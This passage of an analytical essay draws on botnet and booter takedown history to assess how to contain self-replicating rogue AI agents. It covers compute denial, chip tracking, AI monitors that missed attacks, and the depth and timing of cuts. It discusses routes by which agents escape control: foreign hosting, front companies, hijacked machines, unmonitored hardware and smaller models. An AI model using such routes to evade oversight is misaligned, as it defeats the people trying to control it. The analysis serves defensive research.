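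| Takedown | Services taken offline | Fall in attacks | Duration of the fall | Seized services that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 7 | about a third | 10 weeks | at least 1 |
| December 2022 | 48 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks | 25 |
| May 2023 | 11 | no clear fall | none | 11 |

The largest drop in attacks did not last the longest. This comparison is rough because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the December 2022 drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

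The booter market recovered differently after the 2018 and 2022 takedowns. In 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of a recovering market. This looks like the competitive release seen in mice treated for malaria. The 2022 takedown also missed the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, but they stayed about the same size while new small services replaced the lost capacity. Replacement by new services was probably the main process in 2022, because the number of attacks recovered even though the booters that returned under new names had lost 80–90% of their visitors.

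The takedowns also seem to have selected for persistent operators. About half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned, but all 11 of those seized in May 2023 did. If every booter had the same 52% chance of returning, the chance that all 11 would do so is about one in 1,300. Nine of the 11 had already come back once. The first wave had probably driven out the less committed operators and left those who would rebuild every time, and Vu and colleagues suggest something similar. But police could still reach the persistent operators' websites, and seized them again.

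Practice may also have helped booter operators recover faster. In the first wave of takedowns, returning booters took a median of 8 hours to get a site working after registering a new domain. In the second wave, the median was 2 hours, and for the nine booters that police seized twice, it was 1 hour. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that operators had prepared. However, those nine may always have been quicker than the rest, and there are too few of them for a reliable test.

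Some operators also moved to registrars outside the US. US companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave and 69% of those seized in the second, most of which the operators had bought to replace domains they had lost. This is a modest redesign, though with only 13 domains in the second wave, the drop could partly be chance. The real shift may also have been larger, because seizure lists leave out domains that police can't reach.

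Two booters come closer to being hardened survivors. In 2022 US authorities left one large service alone because its hosting and domains were all outside the country. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a second, which had registered a spare domain before it was seized in 2018. Three days after the seizure, the spare domain was among the world's million most popular websites.

Defenders can also miscount attacks when attackers change methods. From March 2019, the attack counts that booters published kept growing, but the counts from the decoy servers levelled off. Collier and colleagues think that booters were switching from bounced traffic, which the decoys can detect, to botnets that attack directly. A defender who relied only on the decoys would have thought the takedown was still working.

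Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024. In April 2026, officials seized another 53 domains, and European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop such attacks, according to news reports listed by the security company Aviatrix. So more than seven years after the 2018 seizures, there were still dozens of booter domains to seize. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), by the same researchers as the 2025 study, sets a more modest goal than elimination, saying it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and gamers and became niche services for committed criminals.

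### Botnets that their operators rebuilt

The computers in a botnet mostly run what their operators send them, so a botnet adapts mainly when its operators redesign it. Some operators responded to the loss of command servers by building peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected computers pass orders to one another and there is no central server to seize. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) measured 11 such botnets active in November 2012, some with around a million infected computers.

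The clearest recorded case of redesign is a version of Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords, that appeared in September 2011. It seems to have been a response to researchers' frequent attacks on the earlier, centralised versions. The new version had no central point of failure, and it automatically blocked computers that contacted it suspiciously often.

Improvements can also build up from one botnet to the next. Storm appeared in January 2007. Researchers believe that Waledac succeeded it in December 2008 and that Kelihos succeeded Waledac in late 2010. Kelihos checked that commands came from its operators, which neither Storm nor Waledac did. Without that check, an outsider could in principle have ordered Storm's computers to remove the malware.

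Kelihos changed little after each takedown. Its first version sent about four billion spam messages a day. Researchers disabled it in September 2011 by giving infected computers false lists of their neighbours, so that they contacted only machines the researchers controlled. The same approach worked on the second version in March 2012. According to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013), a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, and security companies disagreed about whether the old one had gone. A third version, built much like the first two, was still running that November. The operators probably just started again each time, and they had little reason to do more if they could replace a botnet faster than researchers could disable it.

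A long-lived botnet is not necessarily hard to remove. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets, but Rossow and colleagues found that it would have been fairly easy to disable.

In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) tracked three malware operations before, during and after takedowns. They used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year from October 2015. The three operations responded quite differently.

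Dridex, which steals banking passwords, became more active during a two-month campaign against it and wound down only several months later. Ife and colleagues suggest its operators may have expanded in anticipation of the disruption or in retaliation.

Dorkbot, which steals data and installs other malware, dropped sharply after police and security companies seized its servers in December 2015, but it soon recovered, with no lasting change. It had begun rotating between servers in different countries before the takedown. If that is why it recovered, Dorkbot may be an example of a botnet that survived because it was harder to take down.

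Activity from Upatre, a program that installs other malware, fell sharply after Russian police acted against the operators of Dyre, the malware Upatre was best known for installing. Over the following months, Upatre shifted from email services with servers in many countries to a more centralised set of servers. This suggests its operators redesigned it, possibly to gain more control over delivery.

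These readings are tentative because Ife and colleagues had little information about what each takedown removed, so they could not establish what caused the changes. They also warn that the botnets police choose to attack may differ from other botnets.

Two better-known cases are harder to classify. Police seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that delivered malware for other criminals, in January 2021, but it returned that November. Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords from infected computers, reportedly returned after companies and police disrupted it in May 2025. Emotet's ten-month absence suggests that people restarted it, since surviving copies that could still spread would probably have been noticed sooner. But the dates alone don't show whether either program came back harder to remove.

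### What takedowns missed

Infected computers often find their command server by looking up a domain name, and many takedowns therefore work by seizing those names. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that estimates how many names past takedowns missed. The program starts with the names investigators targeted and finds the servers those names had pointed to in the previous week. It then lists other names that pointed to the same servers, and picks out those that known malware had contacted or that had a bad reputation. Finally, it compares how often computers looked up the names in each group.

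Takedowns varied widely in how thorough they were. In the first Kelihos takedown, investigators had found nearly all the domain names that malware was known to use. In a takedown of a Zeus botnet in March 2012, domain names with a bad reputation drew about twice as many lookups as those Microsoft had redirected to its own servers. In September 2012, Microsoft took over 3322.org, which provided domain names to Nitol and other botnets. Names linked to malware on that service drew nearly 14 times as many lookups as the redirected ones. If all those lookups came from infected computers, the takedown reached only about 7% of the traffic.

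Some of the extra names may have been harmless, and a lookup is not the same as an infected computer. But the 3322.org case shows that a takedown can miss far more than it appears to. Some computers were missed because the investigators' list was incomplete, so they needed no special protection. If they infected others with malware that used the same unlisted names, the missed share would grow, as in the earlier arithmetic on selective removal. Nadji and colleagues compared only the 14 days around each takedown, which is too short a period to show that growth.

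The researchers also looked for backup plans in the malware itself. The Kelihos samples from before the 2011 takedown could already switch to peer-to-peer communication, which may have helped the botnet return. But the researchers judged that 42 of 45 botnets active in April 2013 could probably be shut down by seizing domain names alone. Several years of well-publicised takedowns had therefore not made botnets in general harder to shut down, perhaps because most operators had never lost a botnet.

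Peer-to-peer botnets are hard even to count. Rossow and colleagues tried two methods on Sality, a botnet that installs other malware. When they asked infected computers for the addresses of their neighbours, they found about 22,000 addresses in a day. A decoy that joined the network and waited for infected computers to contact it logged about 912,000. A defender who removed every computer found by the first method would have missed nearly 98% of the addresses the decoy logged.

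### Takedowns that lasted

Some takedowns worked, usually because the whole botnet depended on something defenders could seize and keep. DNSChanger made more than 300,000 computers use its operators' servers to look up web addresses, which let the operators replace other people's advertisements with their own. In late 2011 authorities physically seized those servers. Nadji and colleagues report that most people consider the takedown a success.

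Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, took much more work to disrupt. Its later versions generated 50,000 new domain names every day, and the operators needed only one of them to send orders. A coalition of companies and internet authorities worked out how the worm generated the names and registered them all in advance, so the operators couldn't regain control. Vu and colleagues point out that millions of computers were still infected years later. Like a stored copy of an AI agent's weights, these computers were a risk only if someone activated them.

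Other takedowns removed resources that operators could replace or recover. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose customers were mostly criminals. Spam fell by two thirds, then returned to its earlier level as botnets moved to other hosts. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, regained control of their domain names by bribing the company that had registered them.

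According to a summary by Ife and colleagues, Edwards and colleagues found that most botnet takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks. Takedowns that included a seizure appeared to work best in the long term.

Measures aimed at customers could have longer-lasting effects than website seizures. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter marketplace, and attacks stayed about 30% lower for 13 weeks. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while attacks on US targets kept rising, but UK growth resumed within months after the campaign ended. The advertisements, like the daily registration of Conficker's domain names, had to continue for the effect to last.

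### Populations run by people

To show that takedowns select for hardened software, researchers would need to record the traits of a whole population before a takedown, see which members survived, and check whether the survivors' descendants had the same traits. None of these studies does all three. Ife and colleagues come closest, but their download records don't show whether a new copy spread from a survivor or was freshly installed by an operator. The figures on where booters registered their domains cover only the services that police seized.

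The record is better evidence about redesign, where the operators may be a fair stand-in for AI agents that can plan. A capable agent might register a new address, restore a website from a backup and move to another country's hosting companies by itself. Any member of a population of such agents could act as an operator, so arresting one person or seizing one command server would not leave the rest without direction.

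Takedowns can also frighten operators. The day after the December 2022 seizures, someone posted on one booter's channel that the business was risky and unsustainable, and some operators went looking for ordinary programming jobs. Fear of arrest probably explains part of the lasting effect of booter takedowns, but AI agents might not respond to it at all. To the extent that they don't, the record overstates how well takedowns would work against rogue AI.

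The booter evidence may also understate how well takedowns would work against rogue AIs. Booter takedowns left the demand for attacks largely intact, and almost anyone could set up a new service to meet it. A rogue AI population doesn't need customers to survive, but it also has no rivals ready to replace it unless people keep releasing agents or agents keep escaping. If defenders could stop both, there would be no obvious counterpart to the replacement that undid the 2022 booter seizures within six weeks.

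## Denying compute to rogue agents

Police could do little to limit the supply of machines for botnets and booters, which can run on almost any computer. AI agents that run their own model, however, need graphics processors or similar chips, which defenders can try to keep from them. A lasting shortage of these chips would also stop the survivors of a takedown from multiplying again.

If rogue agents can reach $C$ usable chips and each agent needs $c$ of them, the population can't exceed

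$$N_{\text{max}} = \frac{C}{c}$$

If each agent needs eight chips, 800 chips can run at most 100 agents. The number of chips per agent, $c$, depends heavily on the model. The smaller Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested ran on one A100, a data-centre chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. If the model is small enough, one chip can serve several agents, which makes $c$ less than one.

Agents that design their own changes need chips to test them, so the chip supply limits the number of tests as well as the number of agents. Suppose the population with 800 chips uses half of them to run 50 agents and the other half for testing. If each test occupies eight chips for a day, the population can run 50 tests a day. If defenders take away 320 chips, the agents could keep all 400 test chips and run only ten agents on the remaining 80. The defenders would see the population fall by 80%, but the supply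 of new changes would stay the same.

To keep a rogue population very small, defenders would have to deny it almost all chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each agent runs on one chip, defenders could leave only about one chip in 200,000 within reach to hold the population at 100, or one in 2,000 to hold it at 10,000. Most of these chips have owners who would notice losing the use of them, so rogue agents could probably reach only a small share. But nobody has shown that the share is this small, and defenders would probably need takedowns as well.

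### Closing off the supply

The simplest way for a rogue agent to get a chip is to rent one from a cloud company. UK AISI found in early 2025 that models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks. By the end of the year, getting computing power was one of their stronger skills.

BIS, the US agency that controls technology exports, proposed in 2024 to require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Critics consider such checks incompatible with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer that one company turns away can also split its work between several companies or countries.

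Cloud companies could catch some of this by comparing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's total computing from billing and usage logs, report it to BIS twice a year, and share information with each other. Reports twice a year might expose a company that secretly trains a large model, but they would be far too slow for a rogue population that doubles every week. With enough chips, that population could double 26 times between reports.

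The United States now restricts some rented computing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to chips, which BIS did not then treat as an export, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In November BIS issued its own rule, which it says aims to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round export limits (BIS, 2026).

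Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. An agent that rents one chip through a front company in Ohio is far below this limit and is not the kind of customer the rule covers.

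Agents could also use stolen cloud accounts at the owner's expense. A cloud company can suspend these accounts quickly once it or the owner notices. Some software also lets a business cut off its own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can block the credentials an agent needs, for one request or a whole company. The product works only on accounts and agents the business knows about. An agent running a model on an account already used for a lot of AI work may go unnoticed.

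Hijacked machines are harder to control because they have so many owners. Air and colleagues' agents broke in through four kinds of web flaw, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form. Security engineers have known for decades how to prevent SQL injection, but nobody can make every owner do it, and millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm years after its operators lost control of it. Machines with powerful graphics processors are much rarer than ordinary computers, so it would make sense to secure them first.

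Defenders could also track or disable the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in mid-November 2026, would require ways of checking where exported AI chips are. The chip industry's trade association calls the requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman adds that the bill allows periodic inspections, which owners could prepare for, and makes even those optional.

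For rogue agents, a bigger problem is that a chip's location doesn't show what is running on it. An agent on a hijacked server uses a chip that is where it should be. Disabling chips remotely would help more, though defenders would still have to know which ones to switch off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that designers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches for chips.

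AI companies have the most direct control over agents that run on their own computers. OpenAI rebuilt its emergency system after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent's reasoning looks dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

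Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents, but in a test with 40 simulated attacks, its monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. These systems can prevent escapes, and they can cut off an outside agent that rents the company's model if the company recognises it. They cannot stop an agent that runs downloaded weights on someone else's machine.

### How often and how deeply to cut

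While rogue agents have spare chips, defenders have to remove them faster than they multiply. If a population doubles every $d$ days and defenders cut it every $T$ days, it grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ between cuts. To stop it growing over the whole cycle, each cut must remove at least

$$1 - 2^{-T/d}$$

of the agents. A population that doubles weekly grows 16-fold in four weeks, so a cut every four weeks must remove 15 agents in 16, or about 94%, merely to keep the numbers level.

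| Time between cuts | Loss needed if the population doubles weekly | Loss needed if it doubles daily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9% | 50% |
| 1 week | 50% | 99.2% |
| 2 weeks | 75% | all but 1 in 16,000 |
| 4 weeks | 94% | all but 1 in 270 million |

Cutting the population more often also gives new variants fewer chances to arise. A population of 100 agents that doubles weekly grows to 1,600 in four weeks, adding 1,500 copies before defenders cut it back to 100. If they cut it back to 100 every week instead, it adds 400 copies over the same four weeks, and if they do so every day, it adds about 290.

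The table also gives the largest share of agents that each cut can miss without the population growing over time. With four weeks between cuts, defenders can miss one agent in 16, and with weekly cuts they can miss half. These figures hold only if agents escape cuts by chance. If copies inherit whatever kept their parent out of reach, the agents that defenders can't reach will double every week until chips run short, however often defenders cut the rest.

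A list of known agents also goes out of date. In a population that doubles weekly, half of the agents alive today did not exist a week ago, so a week-old list can cover at most half of them. Even a complete list would have to be less than about 16 hours old to remove 94% of the agents in one cut. Defenders don't need a list if they can close off a whole class of machines, such as by fixing a flaw that the agents rely on.

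### The time it takes to respond

Before anyone can cut off rogue agents' compute, someone has to notice the agents and work out what they are. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which the research organisation RAND explored this problem in 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts systems across the country, and the players have to recommend a response before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

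The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and some of those responses were incompatible. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They also thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected systems. It would depend on private owners for information about what the AI was doing, and on manufacturers and operators to switch machines off.

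RAND's researchers wrote the one-week delay into the scenario, so it is not evidence of how long attribution would really take, but it is useful for a rough calculation. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days to detect ordinary intrusions. If detection takes that long and attribution takes another seven days, a population that doubles weekly would grow more than fivefold before anyone acts. One that doubles daily would grow about 131,000-fold, so 100 agents would become 13 million. At one chip each, they would need nearly two thirds of the world's frontier AI chips, so they would run out of usable machines long before then.

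Some measures make sense whoever is responsible, so they can start before attribution. The players identified several, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. A cloud company can also suspend an account for fraud without knowing whether the customer is a criminal or an AI agent. Such routine enforcement could slow a rogue population during the weeks when nobody knows it exists.

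### Disagreement over whether denial can work

Well before agents could copy themselves reliably, Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* (2024) argued that an agent that can reliably earn more than its chips cost, say a dollar an hour each, can pay for further copies until something else limits its growth. Segerie thought that a population able to adapt and hide would be practically impossible to eradicate. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, because agents could lie dormant on local computers or people could download and restart them.

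Several people who replied to Segerie were less worried. One argued that rogue agents would have to spend their time evading shutdown while trying to keep up with AI companies that had far more computing power. Someone else objected that agents skilled at hacking might control more computing power than the companies.

A third reply was that competition among legal AI services would push the price of AI work down to the cost of the computing behind it, leaving a rogue agent no profit to spend on copies. This argument is sensible for agents that earn money legally and pay for their computing, but it has little force for agents that steal either one.

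In November 2024, the evaluation group METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes judged that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down clusters of chips that agents had hidden. METR's researchers disagreed about whether fairly weak agents would ever reach a large scale. Others hold that it is hard to stop agents from committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on computing. However, an agent could use front companies or recruit people to buy chips for it.

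Later evidence mostly supports METR on hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. Clymer later built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip level, but missed all four smaller ones.

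Ownership records help more than satellites, but they also leave gaps. The same analysis reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. They are more hopeful about new chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and their key components. Governments could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

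Koopmanschap and Barten study agreements between states, and most of the thresholds they list are far too high to catch a small group of rogue agents. The strictest would apply monitoring to clusters of 16 or more H100s, while the agent in Air and colleagues' test needed one chip. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't analyze consumer graphics cards, although a small model can run on them.

Since 2024, agents have become much better at breaking into machines and installing working copies of themselves, so the doubt about whether weak agents could spread matters less. AI companies and the US government have also tightened their controls, but mainly over companies' own agents and over very large customers. Agents that need only a few chips now face more obstacles, but few of those obstacles were designed to stop such agents.

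### Options of last resort

If ordinary measures failed, governments might consider much more drastic ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe.

One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Each weapon would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150 explosions. Even then, many data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold. The attack could also devastate power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

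Another option is to shut down the internet. American organisations run most of the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, so the United States might be able to disable it quickly. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, because there are more than 1,500 internet exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

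Vermeer considers specialised software more promising, though still speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. This would lower $C$ in the earlier formula. If they occupied 90% of the machines that rogue agents could otherwise use, the maximum population would fall by 90%. The machines' owners would lose that computing power too.

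To compete with a capable AI, the vermin would also have to modify themselves, which would make them a second self-copying population under natural selection. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. Selection is another reason not to rely on the switch, because if a change removed it from one copy, that copy's descendants would survive when people switched off the rest.

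Vermeer also considers "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI. It could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could get, which would be an advantage if ability depends on computing power. But defenders might have to give it so much independence that they could lose control of it too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning matter more.

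### Selection for frugal agents

Taking away chips puts agents that need many of them at a disadvantage. Suppose rogue agents can reach 100 machines with eight chips each and 900 machines with one. These machines can run 100 agents that need eight chips each, or 1,700 that need one. If defenders then secure all the eight-chip machines, none of the eight-chip agents can run, but 900 of the one-chip agents still can.

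An advantage this large would rarely be lost to chance. Agents that can plan might not have to wait for it to arise, because they could switch to a smaller model as soon as they had trouble finding large machines.

Denying compute also favours agents that use less policed hardware. Cloud companies' records don't cover machines that businesses keep on their own premises, and strict checks in one country give an advantage to agents that rent in another. Agents can easily pass this preference to their copies as a list of places where nobody checked users.

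The agents that need the least compute don't run a model themselves. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of text files and rent their model from a company, so chip tracking would hardly affect them. The company can see an agent's requests and close its account, so pushing agents towards this design could help defenders if AI companies were good at recognising them. If the companies were not, the agents would have access to much better models than they could run themselves.

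Agents that run a small model of their own would lose some ability. In Air and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model that fits on one chip left working copies less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. A less capable model would probably also design fewer useful changes per test, though it could run more tests on the same chips.

If agents need to work together, a less capable group may also need more members before it can grow. Suppose switching to a smaller model raises that minimum from about 90 agents to 463, the two figures in Crawley and Tanaka's example, but cuts the chips per agent from eight to one. With 400 chips, the population could then have 400 agents instead of 50. It would still be too small to grow, but it would have about 86% of the minimum instead of about 56%.

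The loss of ability may also be temporary, since the same one-chip model did much better than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025. If a new open model does the same work with half as many chips, $c$ halves and the maximum population doubles. To keep the limit the same, defenders would have to halve the number of chips that rogue agents can reach each time this happens.
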